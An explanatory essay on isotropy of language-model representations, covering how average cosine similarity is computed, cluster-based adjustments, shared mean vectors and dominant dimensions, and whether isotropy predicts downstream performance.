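# Isotropy of language-model representations as a predictor of downstream performance

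## Word vectors, directions and the case for even spread

A language model assigns probabilities to the next word of a text. It represents each word it processes as a vector, a list of several hundred to several thousand numbers. Isotropy is the even spread of these vectors over all directions in their space, and anisotropy is its absence. Many language models are quite anisotropic, so the vectors for two unrelated words, such as "lemon" and "parliament", point in much the same direction. Many researchers have regarded this as a defect and low anisotropy as a sign of a good model. Researchers disagree about whether low anisotropy predicts downstream performance, meaning results on the tasks people use a model for rather than training loss.

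### From text to hidden representations

The idea of a word as a point in space goes back to 1950s linguistics and the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word but sees it near "garlic", "rice" and "salty" will guess that it is a leafy green, because "spinach" and "chard" appear near the same words. The simplest way to use this is to count how often every other word appears near a given word and treat the row of counts as its vector. Methods such as word2vec and GloVe learn much shorter vectors, typically of 300 numbers, from the same kind of evidence.

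All of these vectors are static, meaning that each type, or vocabulary entry, has a single vector. Every occurrence of a type in a text gets that same vector, so "bank" has the same numbers whether the sentence is about a river or a loan.

Contextual vectors remove that limitation. Today they come mostly from transformers, the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a static vector for each in a table with one row per type. Current models still use such a table, and Shravan (2026) calculates in *Kronecker Embeddings* that it has more than 500 million parameters when the vocabulary has about 130,000 types and each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from other positions in the text into every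 vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. The vector that a layer outputs for a particular occurrence of a token is that occurrence's hidden representation at that layer.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden representation by the unembedding matrix, which again has one row per type, to get a score for every possible next token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials, called the normaliser. GPT-3 has 96 layers, representations of 12,288 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 types, according to the lecture notes *Transformers*.

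So the same type has a different hidden representation at each occurrence. A course at Vassar College (2025) illustrates the need for this with "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where changing "tired" to "wide" changes what "it" refers to. (Only a model that reads in both directions, such as BERT, can reflect this in the vector for "it". In a left-to-right model such as GPT-2 the deciding word comes too late, and the difference shows up in the vectors from that word on.)

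### Cosine similarity and two notions of evenness

To compare two vectors, one could multiply them coordinate by coordinate and add up the products. This inner product grows with the length of the vectors, though, as Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, notes, and the usual remedy is to divide by both lengths. The result is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

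The cosine is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with counts from Wikipedia. If a word's vector contains only the number of times it appears near "computer" and near "pie", then "digital" is (1670, 5) and "cherry" is (2, 442). The inner product is 1670 × 2 + 5 × 442 = 5550, the lengths are about 1670 and 442, and the cosine is 0.0075, so the vectors are nearly at right angles. The vector for "information", (3325, 5), is about twice as long as the one for "digital", but the cosine between them is almost exactly 1.

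Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, the width of the smaller BERT and GPT-2 models, the cosine between them averages 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.036. An average cosine well above zero between unrelated words is therefore unexpected, so it became a measure of anisotropy.

"Even spread" can mean that the vectors point equally in all directions from the origin, or that their variance is even. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) uses the second meaning. It defines a set of points as isotropic when its covariance matrix is proportional to the identity, which means that the points vary equally along every axis and the coordinates are uncorrelated. In three dimensions, a ball of points meets this definition, but a disk or a line does not. A round cloud centred on the origin is even in both senses. If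 the same cloud is moved far from the origin, its variance doesn't change, but all its vectors now point roughly the same way. Vectors can also point equally in all directions but have uneven variance, for example when those along one axis are ten times as long as the rest. Much of the disagreement in this literature depends on which of the two properties a paper measures.

### A normaliser that hardly changes

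The theoretical argument for isotropy comes from work on static vectors. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, wanted to explain why short word vectors capture co-occurrence so well, and they built a simple model of how text arises. A "discourse vector" $c$, standing for what the text is currently about, drifts slowly through space. At each step the model emits word $w$, with vector $v_w$, with probability

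$$\Pr[w \mid c] = \frac{\exp(\langle v_w, c\rangle)}{Z_c}, \qquad Z_c = \sum_{w'} \exp(\langle v_{w'}, c\rangle).$$

This is a softmax with normaliser $Z_c$, which is awkward to work with because it depends on $c$ and sums over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the word vectors have no preferred direction; formally, each is a draw from a spherical Gaussian times a random, bounded scale. For a fixed $c$, the normaliser is then a sum of many independent terms and stays close to its expected value, which by symmetry depends only on the length of $c$. So $Z_c$ is nearly the same constant $Z$ for almost every $c$. If most word vectors pointed in one direction instead, $Z_c$ would be large for a $c$ in that direction and small for a $c$ in the opposite direction.

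With a constant normaliser $Z$, Arora and colleagues derive short formulas. In $d$ dimensions, the log-probability of a word is about $\|v_w\|^2/2d - \log Z$, so more frequent words have longer vectors. The inner product of two word vectors, divided by $d$, approximates their pointwise mutual information, which is the log of the ratio between how often the words occur together and how often they would by chance. Ignoring a constant normaliser also greatly reduces the computation needed for training.

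They checked the assumption on vectors for 68,430 words, trained on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Over 1,000 random directions for $c$, the normaliser mostly stayed between 0.9 and 1.1 times its mean. The squared length of a vector correlated with log frequency at 0.75, as the theory predicts. These results are decent support for the model. However, the argument assumes isotropy to make the integrals tractable, and it doesn't imply that the more isotropic of two sets of vectors will do better at a task. The check with random directions is also rather lenient. A random direction in a few hundred dimensions is nearly at right angles to any particular one, so if all the word vectors shared a component, 1,000 random draws would mostly miss it.

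### Subtracting what all words share

Static word vectors do share a common direction. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, examined several sets of them, including the RAND-WALK vectors, and found that the mean over the vocabulary is far from zero. Its length is between a sixth and a half of the average length of a word vector. Even after they subtracted the mean, about ten directions out of 300 held a disproportionate share of the variance. Coordinates along the top two correlated with word frequency.

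Their remedy first subtracts the mean vector from every vector. It then finds the principal components, the directions along which the centred vectors vary most, and removes each vector's component along the top $D$ of them. As a rule of thumb, $D$ is a hundredth of the dimension; they used 3 for word2vec and 2 for GloVe. Ordinary dimension reduction does the reverse, keeping the strongest directions and discarding the weakest. On their measure of isotropy, the ratio of the smallest to the largest value of the normaliser over a set of directions, word2vec rose from 0.7 to 0.95 and GloVe from 0.065 to 0.6.

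They then compared the vectors before and after on four kinds of test. Word similarity tests check whether the cosines between word vectors rank pairs of words as human raters do. Categorisation tests check whether a clustering algorithm groups "bear" with "cat" rather than with "city". Analogy tests use the vectors to find the word that stands to Chicago as Texas stands to Houston. Sentence similarity tests measure how well the cosines between averaged word vectors correlate with human scores. The table gives average changes, computed from their results, in points on a scale of 100; for analogies, it uses the total score. TSCCA is another set of static vectors, made by a spectral method.

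| Vectors | Length of mean ÷ average length | Word similarity | Categorisation | Analogies | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.34 | +0.95 | +7.4 | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| GloVe | 0.38 | +2.4 | +0.4 | +0.3 | +7.6 |
| RAND-WALK | 0.31 | +4.4 | +2.9 | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| TSCCA | 0.18 | +0.1 | +1.9 | +0.05 | +0.2 |

The operation takes only a few lines of code and raises every average, but individual results are less uniform. GloVe drops from 76.96 to 74.36 on RG65, a small set of word pairs, and one of word2vec's large categorisation gains comes from a set of 44 words, where nine points amount to four words. Analogy scores barely change, which Mu and Viswanath suggest is because solving an analogy involves subtracting one vector from another, and this cancels the shared mean.

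The size of the gain does not follow isotropy very closely either. GloVe starts out much less isotropic than word2vec and gains far more on sentence similarity, as expected if isotropy matters, but word2vec gains more on categorisation. Deleting the directions also removes word-frequency information that is irrelevant to meaning, as well as making the vectors more isotropic. Either effect could produce the gains, and these tests cannot separate them.

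Mu and Viswanath also tried text classification, where a neural network takes the word vectors as input and learns to label sentences or reviews. They report improvements in 34 of 40 comparisons. I would discount this somewhat, if only because they let $D$ vary from 0 to 4 and kept the best result.

Almost a third of the summed change also comes from a single case, a simple recurrent network on IMDb film reviews, whose score rose from 52.76 to 76.07 with GloVe vectors. With two possible labels, 52.76 is barely better than guessing, so the network had learned almost nothing from the unprocessed vectors, and the processing may simply have made it easier to train. In a further experiment, each network had an adjustable offset that it subtracted from every input vector. The offsets learned from raw and from centred vectors differed by roughly the mean vector (the average cosine between that difference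 and the mean was 0.66). A trained classifier can therefore do much of the centring itself, unlike a plain cosine comparison.

The theory also does not require removing the shared mean and the few dominant directions from the word vectors. Mu and Viswanath prove that the formula for pointwise mutual information still holds when both are present, as long as they stay within certain bounds.

### The step to contextual models

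The work above concerned static vectors. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the hidden representations of BERT, GPT-2 and an older model, ELMo, and found them anisotropic in almost every layer. In GPT-2's last layer, two random words had a cosine similarity close to 1. Ethayarajh found this surprising because isotropy had benefited static vectors, and suggested that penalizing anisotropy during training might give better results. Ethayarajh also noted that contextual models had already brought large improvements despite being highly anisotropic.

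*Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (Rudman and Eickhoff, 2023) reports earlier claims that anisotropy squeezes representations into a narrow cone, obscures linguistic information and hurts results on downstream tasks. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) still says the field has generally considered high anisotropy detrimental. *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?* (Ait-Saada and Nadif, 2023), however, points out that nobody had established a relationship between anisotropy and performance, despite the effort spent on reducing it.

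People had good reason to want isotropy to predict downstream performance, since they could then rank models without labelled data or benchmarks. Computing an average cosine takes only some text and a few minutes. Models also differ a great deal in their geometry. Shravan compared the input embedding tables of six recent models and found that GPT-OSS-120B's was about sixty times as anisotropic as the next.

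But the evidence from static vectors does not establish that conclusion. Mu and Viswanath changed the geometry of vectors that were already trained, and mostly scored them with cosine. Ranking models by isotropy means comparing systems that also differ in size, data and training, often on tasks where later layers or a trained classifier process the vectors and no cosine is computed. The claim to be tested is that models with lower inter-type cosine similarity (the average cosine between hidden representations of different types) perform better downstream. It is therefore much stronger than the results that inspired it.

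## How inter-type cosine similarity is computed

To measure inter-type cosine similarity, a researcher runs a text corpus through a model, saves the hidden representation of every occurrence at one layer, and groups the vectors by type, so that all the vectors for "bank" are together. The researcher then picks two different types at random, draws one occurrence of each, and computes the cosine between the two vectors. The average over many such pairs is the layer's inter-type cosine similarity on that corpus.

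### Between types and within a type

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, paired this average with a second one for occurrences of the same type. Write $\phi(t_i)$ for the representation of a randomly drawn occurrence of type $t_i$, and $\phi'(t_i)$ for the representation of another occurrence of that type. With $\mathbb{E}$ standing for an average, the two measures are

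$$S_{\text{inter}} = \mathbb{E}_{i\neq j}\big[\cos(\phi(t_i),\phi(t_j))\big], \qquad S_{\text{intra}} = \mathbb{E}_{i}\big[\cos(\phi(t_i),\phi'(t_i))\big].$$

Intra-type similarity measures how little the context changes a type's vector. It equals 1 if the layer gives a type the same vector in every context, as a static table does. *Is isotropy a good proxy for generalization in time series forecasting* (Shelim, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same inter-type formula with "token" in place of "type". Its models forecast series of numbers, such as exchange rates or hospital patient counts, so a type can be an interval of values instead of a word.

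A small example in two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a text contains three types with two occurrences each, and that the layer outputs these vectors of length 1:

- bank: (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6)
- river: (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1)
- the: (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8)

For vectors of length 1 the cosine is just the inner product. "Bank" and "river" have two occurrences each, so there are four ways to draw one of each, with cosines 0.6, 0, 0.96 and 0.6. Their average is 0.54. The same calculation for the other combinations gives this table, with the intra-type values on the diagonal:

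| | bank | river | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| bank | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| river | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| the | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

The inter-type similarity is the average of 0.54, 0.84 and 0.84, which is 0.74. The intra-type similarity is the average of the diagonal, about 0.85. By the usual interpretation, this layer is quite anisotropic, and all six vectors do lie in one quarter of the plane. But the averages don't show how individual occurrences compare. One occurrence of "bank" has exactly the same vector as one occurrence of "the", so those two are closer to each other than the two occurrences of "bank" are.

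Intra-type similarity can also mix several meanings of a word. Simons (2024), in *Meaning at the Planck Scale?*, collected 2,900 occurrences of "Planck" from physics papers and labelled each by hand, for instance as the space mission, the system of units or the Max Planck Society. Simons then clustered the vectors and computed average cosines separately for pairs within a cluster and pairs from different clusters. A single intra-type figure for "Planck" would combine these two averages and would depend on how often each sense appears in the corpus.

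### What counts as near zero

Cosines between random vectors scatter around zero. If we rotate the coordinates so that one unit vector lies along the first axis, its cosine with a second, random unit vector is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, and all the coordinates have the same distribution, so each square averages $1/d$. The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$. This is the 0.036 given earlier for 768 dimensions, and 0.009 for the 12,288 dimensions of GPT-3. In the two dimensions of the example it is 0.71, so a cosine of 0.74 between two random vectors would not be unusual.

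Averaging reduces the scatter in cosine similarity. Over 1,000 independent pairs of random vectors in 768 dimensions, the average has a standard error of only 0.001. An average of 0.02 would therefore be significantly different from zero, but nobody would worry about a layer with that value. The chance level is useful as a floor, but neither it nor the formula sets a threshold between "isotropic" and "anisotropic".

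### Choices that move the number

Papers that report a model's "average cosine similarity" may compute it in quite different ways. The choice that matters most is probably whether to sample by type or by frequency. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) averages the cosine similarity between pairs of representations drawn uniformly from the validation set of WikiText-103, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. Each type therefore counts in proportion to its frequency, and both representations in a pair can be of the same type.

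In the example above, suppose "the" made up 80% of the text and the other two types 10% each, with the averages in the table unchanged. About 64% of draws would pair "the" with "the", and the result would rise from 0.74 to 0.91. Discarding pairs of identical types would lower it only to 0.82, because most of the remaining pairs include "the".

Two words drawn at random from English prose are the same word roughly 1% of the time, so pairs of identical types barely affect the result. But function words and punctuation make up about half of running text and only a tiny part of the vocabulary. Sampling by frequency therefore mostly describes words like "of" and "the", while sampling by type mostly describes rarer nouns, names and word fragments. Either is reasonable to measure, but the two shouldn't be mixed in the same comparison, and a paper's wording does not always make clear which one it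 used.

When a model splits a rare word into pieces, a researcher can treat every piece as a type, keep only the first piece, or average the pieces into one vector per word. Averaging tends to raise the cosine. Suppose half of every vector's squared length comes from a component that all vectors share, and the other half from a component unrelated to that of any other vector. The cosine between two vectors is then 0.5. If each word is the average of two such pieces, the shared component is unchanged but the squared length of the unrelated component halves to 0.25, so the cosine rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or 0.67. Pieces of the same word usually resemble each other, so the real effect should be smaller.

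The split also determines what counts as a different type. GPT-2's vocabulary has separate entries for "bank" with and without a leading space, and more entries for the capitalised forms. Under the formula, any two of these entries form an inter-type pair, although most readers would call them the same word.

Inter-type cosine similarity can differ by several tenths between layers of the same model. Simons averages the last four layers into one vector before comparing occurrences, as is common for BERT-type models, and the resulting cosines need not match those of any single layer. Even "the last layer" is ambiguous, because many transformers rescale the coordinates once more after it, which changes the angles between vectors. Software can return the vectors from before or after that step.

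A modest sample is enough to estimate the average cosine precisely. If individual cosines in a layer have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average over 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of about 0.003. A thousand saved vectors yield 499,500 pairs, but these share vectors and so provide much less information than the same number of independent pairs. A larger sample cannot correct for an unrepresentative corpus. Short image captions and encyclopaedia articles contain different words in different contexts, so the average can change with the choice of corpus.

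### Ethayarajh's measurements

Later papers often cite the figures Ethayarajh published in 2019 for ELMo, which has two layers above its input, and the 12-layer versions of BERT and GPT-2. Ethayarajh used sentences from the 2012 to 2016 SemEval semantic similarity tasks because the same words recur in them in different contexts. For example, one sentence describes a dog running on a road, and another describes a dog trying to get bacon off its back. Ethayarajh excluded words with fewer than five distinct contexts and based each estimate on 1,000 randomly sampled word representations.

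In GPT-2, the average cosine between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. BERT and ELMo also became more anisotropic towards the top, with some exceptions. For example, BERT's second-to-last layer was much more anisotropic than its last. The only isotropic layer in the study was ELMo's input layer, which computes a static vector from a word's letters and ignores context and position. Ethayarajh concluded that anisotropy is inherent to contextualisation, or at least a by-product of it.

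Ethayarajh describes the sample as words drawn uniformly at random, but the formula in the paper draws from the set of all word occurrences, so more frequent words are sampled more often. Strictly speaking, the results are therefore not inter-type similarities. The difference hardly matters for a value near 1, but it might for the 0.6 in the middle layers, and a later study that samples by type may not match that figure exactly.

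Ethayarajh did not want the average cosine mainly as a grade for the model. It served as a baseline for interpreting other similarities. The main quantity of interest was self-similarity, the average cosine between the representations of one word in its $n$ different contexts. This is intra-type similarity for a single type. Suppose a word has a self-similarity of 0.95. In an isotropic layer that would mean its vector barely reacts to context. If two random words had an average cosine of 0.99, though, the same 0.95 would mean that occurrences of this one word differ more from each other than random words do. The correction subtracts the baseline of the layer:

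$$\text{SelfSim}^*(w) = \text{SelfSim}(w) - \text{Baseline}.$$

After this correction, self-similarity fell from the lower to the upper layers in all three models, which Ethayarajh took to mean that upper layers make representations more specific to their context. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest self-similarity, even though they have few distinct senses. Ethayarajh inferred that the variety of contexts a word appears in affects how much its representations vary more than its number of meanings does. With the same correction, words within one sentence were more alike than random words in every layer of BERT, but no more alike than random words in GPT-2.

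Subtracting the baseline limits corrected self-similarity to at most 1 minus the baseline, which is a weakness when the baseline is high. In the earlier example, 0.85 minus 0.74 leaves 0.11, out of a possible 0.26. With a baseline of 0.99, no word can score above 0.01, whether or not its vectors change with context. Ethayarajh describes the representations in GPT-2's last layer as almost maximally context-specific, but that result is partly due to this limit. Dividing the corrected value by 1 minus the baseline would avoid the problem (the example then gives 0.11 / 0.26, or about 0.42), although it would also magnify small estimation errors in a layer with a baseline near 1.

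### Clusters, and the adjusted measure

All of these averages treat a layer as one cloud of points, which Cai and colleagues argue is misleading. They find isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds (curved surfaces that a few coordinates can describe) in the hidden representations. If a layer consists of separate clusters, the two points in a random pair often come from different clusters, and the average cosine then depends mostly on where the clusters lie relative to the origin. For example, if two tight clusters of equal size lie far from the origin on perpendicular axes, pairs within a cluster have cosines near 1 and pairs across clusters have cosines near 0. The average is then about 0.5 however the points within each cluster are arranged.

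Their adjusted measure looks inside the clusters instead. The procedure has three steps. First, a clustering algorithm divides the representations of the layer into groups. Second, each group is centred separately: subtract a cluster's own mean from every vector in it. Third, compute the inter-type average inside each cluster and average the results over the clusters. If $\phi_c(t_i)$ is the representation of a random occurrence of type $t_i$ in cluster $c$, and $\bar\phi_c(t_i)$ is the same vector after subtraction of the cluster mean, the adjusted inter-type cosine similarity is

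$$S'_{\text{inter}} = \mathbb{E}_c\Big[\mathbb{E}_{i\neq j}\big[\cos(\bar\phi_c(t_i),\bar\phi_c(t_j))\big]\Big].$$

A plain average over clusters weights small and large clusters equally. One type can also belong to several clusters, since its occurrences may lie in different parts of the representation space.

Shelim and colleagues follow the same procedure and explain how they choose the clusters. They use k-means, which places $k$ centres and alternates between assigning each point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its points. They choose $k$ using the silhouette score, which compares each point's average distance to the other points in its own cluster with its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The score is close to 1 when clusters are compact and far apart, so a researcher can try several values of $k$ and keep the one with the highest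 score.

The representations from their forecasting models form separate or slightly overlapping clusters when plotted along the three directions of greatest variance. In the eighth layer of one model, Lag-Llama, those directions account for 94% of the variance, so the plot omits little. Unlike the unadjusted measure, the adjusted similarity depends somewhat on the clustering method and $k$, which determine the means to subtract.

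With this adjustment, Cai and colleagues found inter-type similarities near zero, including for GPT-2, and concluded that isotropy "indeed exists in the space" within clusters. If that were right, the high averages that Ethayarajh reported would reflect the positions of the clusters, and there would be little wrong with how vectors are arranged inside them. It would also make the success of these models less puzzling, and that puzzle was part of the motivation for the study.

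How much does a near-zero value prove, though? Rudman and colleagues object that subtracting the mean pushes the average cosine towards zero regardless of how the points are distributed. A short calculation supports them. Let a cluster contain $n$ vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$ that sum to zero after centring. Then

$$0 = \Big\|\sum_i v_i\Big\|^2 = \sum_i \|v_i\|^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}\langle v_i, v_j\rangle.$$

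If all the vectors have the same length, dividing by the squared length shows that the $n(n-1)$ cosines between different vectors add up to $-n$. Their average is therefore exactly $-1/(n-1)$, whatever the shape of the cloud. For a cluster of 1,000 vectors, that is about −0.001.

When vectors differ in length, their average cosine can be far from zero even after centring, but only in extreme cases. For example, 99 points at −1 on a line and one point at 99 have a mean of zero, but their average cosine is 0.96. The measure of Cai and colleagues also leaves out pairs of the same type, which can change the value in a cluster that one type dominates. For most clusters of ordinary size, a value near zero is roughly what centring alone produces.

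The six vectors of the earlier example behave this way. Centring them as one cluster changes their inter-type similarity from 0.74 to −0.21, close to the −0.2 that the formula gives for six vectors of equal length. Yet the centred points are far from evenly spread, with about ten times as much variance along one diagonal as along the other. The clusters are real and explain part of the high raw averages, but the near-zero adjusted values are much weaker evidence that the clusters themselves are isotropic.

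### GPT-2 under a different measure

Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, tested the same idea without cosines. They took GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa representations of the development set of STS-B, a sentence similarity benchmark, clustered them with k-means, and centred each cluster. They then computed Mu and Viswanath's partition score, the ratio of the smallest to the largest sum of exponentials over the principal directions. A perfectly isotropic set scores close to 1.

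| | GPT-2 | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprocessed | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 0.00005 | 0.000003 |
| Centred as one cluster | 2 × 10⁻²²⁰ | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| 3 clusters | 9 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | 0.040 | 0.290 |
| 6 clusters | 1 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.125 | 0.453 |
| 9 clusters | 1 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.131 | 0.545 |
| 20 clusters | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 0.262 | 0.603 |

For BERT and RoBERTa, clustering raises the score by several orders of magnitude, and Rajaee and Pilehvar call the result almost isotropic. That description is too strong for BERT, whose smallest sum is still only about a quarter of its largest, but the direction of the change agrees with Cai and colleagues. GPT-2's result does not, because its score remains effectively zero despite a very large relative increase.

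Rajaee and Pilehvar's explanation is that average cosine similarity can be near zero in a space that is far from isotropic. After centring, they plotted GPT-2's vectors and found them spread around a line. Two random points on a line through the origin have a cosine of 1 if they are on the same side of the origin and −1 if they are on opposite sides. With half the points on each side, these values cancel and the average is close to zero, even though the points lie along a single direction in a 768-dimensional space. GPT-2 is therefore a real example of the gap between cosine similarity and isotropy that Rudman and colleagues describe.

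The explanation is convincing for cosine similarity, but the partition score also depends on the vectors' lengths. Doubling every vector leaves the cosines unchanged but doubles every exponent in the sums, which can drastically lower the score. A ratio of 10⁻¹⁷⁴ corresponds to a difference of about 400 in the exponents, which requires very long vectors. Some of the gap between GPT-2 and the other two models may therefore come from the scale of its representations. The plot is better evidence than the scores because a line is uneven at any scale.

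Rajaee and Pilehvar also used the clusters in a variant of Mu and Viswanath's method. It finds the strongest directions inside each cluster, instead of in the whole set, and removes only those. They compared both versions with unprocessed vectors on seven sentence similarity datasets, where the score is the correlation with human ratings. The table gives averages over the seven datasets.

| | Unprocessed | Directions removed globally | Directions removed per cluster |
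|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 35.7 | 59.2 | 61.8 |
| BERT | 56.4 | 63.9 | 65.9 |
| RoBERTa | 52.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from the global version, and the cluster version adds about two or three points. On six classification tasks, where a small trained network received BERT's vectors as input, the average rose from 61.2 to 62.1 with the global version and to 63.2 with the cluster version. These gains are far smaller than those on the similarity tests.

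These gains are hard to attribute to isotropy alone, because the removed directions also carry information. Many of the clusters consist of punctuation and function words, and the strongest directions in these clusters reflect sentence structure. For example, the full stops in "A man is crying." and "A woman is dancing." have similar vectors, even though the sentences have little meaning in common.

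Using text with hand-labelled word senses, Rajaee and Pilehvar measured distances between occurrences of the same verb. In BERT, occurrences with the same tense but different meanings were on average 14.2 apart, and those with the same meaning but different tenses were 14.9 apart, so tense affected distance more than meaning did. After the removal, the distances were 10.5 and 10.3, so meaning had the larger effect. That change raises scores on tests of meaning whether or not the vectors also became more evenly spread.

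## What makes the average cosine high

The cosine between two vectors depends on where the origin lies and on the scale of each coordinate, and either can be changed without losing information in the vectors. In language models, the average cosine is high largely because all the vectors share a component, which shifts them away from the origin, and because a few coordinates have very large values.

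### A shared mean

Write each vector in a layer as $m + z$, where $m$ is the mean of all the vectors and $z$ is the part that differs between occurrences. Suppose that $z$ is isotropic, averages zero, and is independent for any two occurrences. The inner product of two vectors is then

$$(m+z)\cdot(m+z') = \|m\|^2 + m\cdot z' + m\cdot z + z\cdot z'.$$

The last three terms average zero, which leaves $\|m\|^2$. The squared length of a vector averages $\|m\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|z\|^2$, and in high dimensions it varies little from one vector to the next, so we can simply divide:

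$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|z\|^2}.$$

If $\|m\|^2$ is 9 and $\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2$ is 1, the average cosine is 0.9, which most papers would call strongly anisotropic. Centring brings it down to about 0 but doesn't change the distance between any two vectors, because $m$ cancels when we subtract one from the other. A linear classifier that labels a vector $x$ by the sign of $w\cdot x + b$ can also make the same decisions after centring if we replace its bias $b$ with $b + w\cdot m$.

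The value near 0 is no more informative, because centring alone produces it. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves the identity behind this (see the previous section). It also withdraws claims from an earlier version that relied on such averages.

A direct check for a shared mean is the mean-norm ratio, which Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, computed for three models of program code. It divides the length of the mean vector by the mean length of the vectors. For $M$ vectors $h_1,\dots,h_M$,

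$$\text{MNR} = \frac{\big\|\frac{1}{M}\sum_i h_i\big\|}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_i \|h_i\|}.$$

A ratio near 1 indicates a dominant shared direction. Mu and Viswanath's figures of 0.18 to 0.38 for static vectors, given earlier, are the same ratio. In the example above, the ratio is $3/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.95, and its square is 0.9, the average cosine. These match because, when all vectors have the same length, squaring the ratio and expanding the sum gives exactly the average cosine over all pairs, including each vector's pair with itself. The average cosine of such a set therefore adds no information beyond the length of its mean.

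Real vectors differ in length, but the relationship holds well in the three code models. The table shows the lowest and highest values across each model's layers, along with the squares.

| | Average cosine | Mean-norm ratio | Ratio squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarEncoder | 0.94–0.98 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.94–0.98 |
| CodeLlama | 0.74–0.97 | 0.85–0.99 | 0.72–0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.84–0.95 | 0.92–0.97 | 0.85–0.94 |

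The length of the mean vector varies widely, even among models built for the same purpose. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) tested five models that turn whole texts into vectors, and their mean vectors had lengths from 0.19 to 0.85. If these models output vectors of length 1, as such models usually do, their average cosines would range from about 0.04 to 0.72. Subtracting the mean changed the models' benchmark scores by at most 0.15 percentage points.

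Diera and colleagues represent each program by the average of its token vectors. This raises the cosine further, as with the averaged word pieces in the previous section, because averaging $n$ vectors divides $\mathbb{E}\|z\|^2$ by $n$. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, derived this result and tested it on random vectors. Their vectors had 4,096 coordinates of noise with standard deviation 1, plus a shared mean of length 10. The formula gives an expected cosine of 0.02 for two single vectors of this kind, 0.71 for two averages of 100 vectors, and 0.79 if one of those averages covers 333 vectors instead. The measured cosines changed with the number of vectors averaged, as the formula predicted.

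Text length affects cosines enough to distort comparisons. Mitra and Kumar measured how much closer solutions in other programming languages were to the Python solution than to one another. In CodeLlama-7B, the ratio of the programs' lengths alone explained 72% of the variation in that measure. Average cosines for whole texts are therefore not comparable with those for single tokens or texts of a different length.

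### A few coordinates among hundreds

Suppose every vector has one coordinate equal to 10 and a hundred others that are +1 or −1 at random. The squared length of each vector is 100 + 100 = 200. In the inner product of two vectors, the large coordinate contributes 100 and the others contribute 0 on average, so the expected cosine is 100/200 = 0.5. All of it comes from one of the 101 coordinates, which has the same value for every word. This is a special case of a shared mean, with all of $m$ along one axis.

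Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, looked for such coordinates in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, in versions with 12 layers and 768 dimensions. The cosine is a sum over coordinates, so it splits into one contribution per dimension:

$$CC_i(u,v) = \frac{u_i v_i}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}, \qquad \cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} CC_i(u,v).$$

They averaged each dimension's contribution over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens and divided by the average cosine to get that dimension's share. If anisotropy were a property of the whole space, each of the 768 dimensions would have a share of about 0.13%.

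A dimension can contribute a large share of the average cosine without determining which pairs look similar. In the example above, the coordinate at 10 adds the same 0.5 to every cosine, so all differences between pairs come from the other hundred coordinates. If that coordinate were instead +10 or −10 with equal probability, the average cosine would be 0, but individual cosines would be around 0.5 when its sign was the same in both vectors and around −0.5 when it was different. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore ran a second test, in which they removed the dimensions with the largest shares, recomputed the cosine of every pair, and calculated how much of the variation in the original cosines the new ones explained.

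| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of top dimension | Share of top three | Variation explained without top dimension | Variation explained without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 11 | 0.64 | 27.5% | 80.9% | 96.7% | 35.2% |
| GPT-2, 12 | 0.89 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 81.9% | 23.2% |
| BERT, 11 | 0.51 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| RoBERTa, 12 | 0.75 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 56.6% | 30.1% |
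| XLNet, 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 12.4% | 15.0% |
| word2vec | 0.13 | 3.1% | 7.7% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| GloVe | 0.10 | 10.5% | 29.6% | 98.7% | 95.4% |

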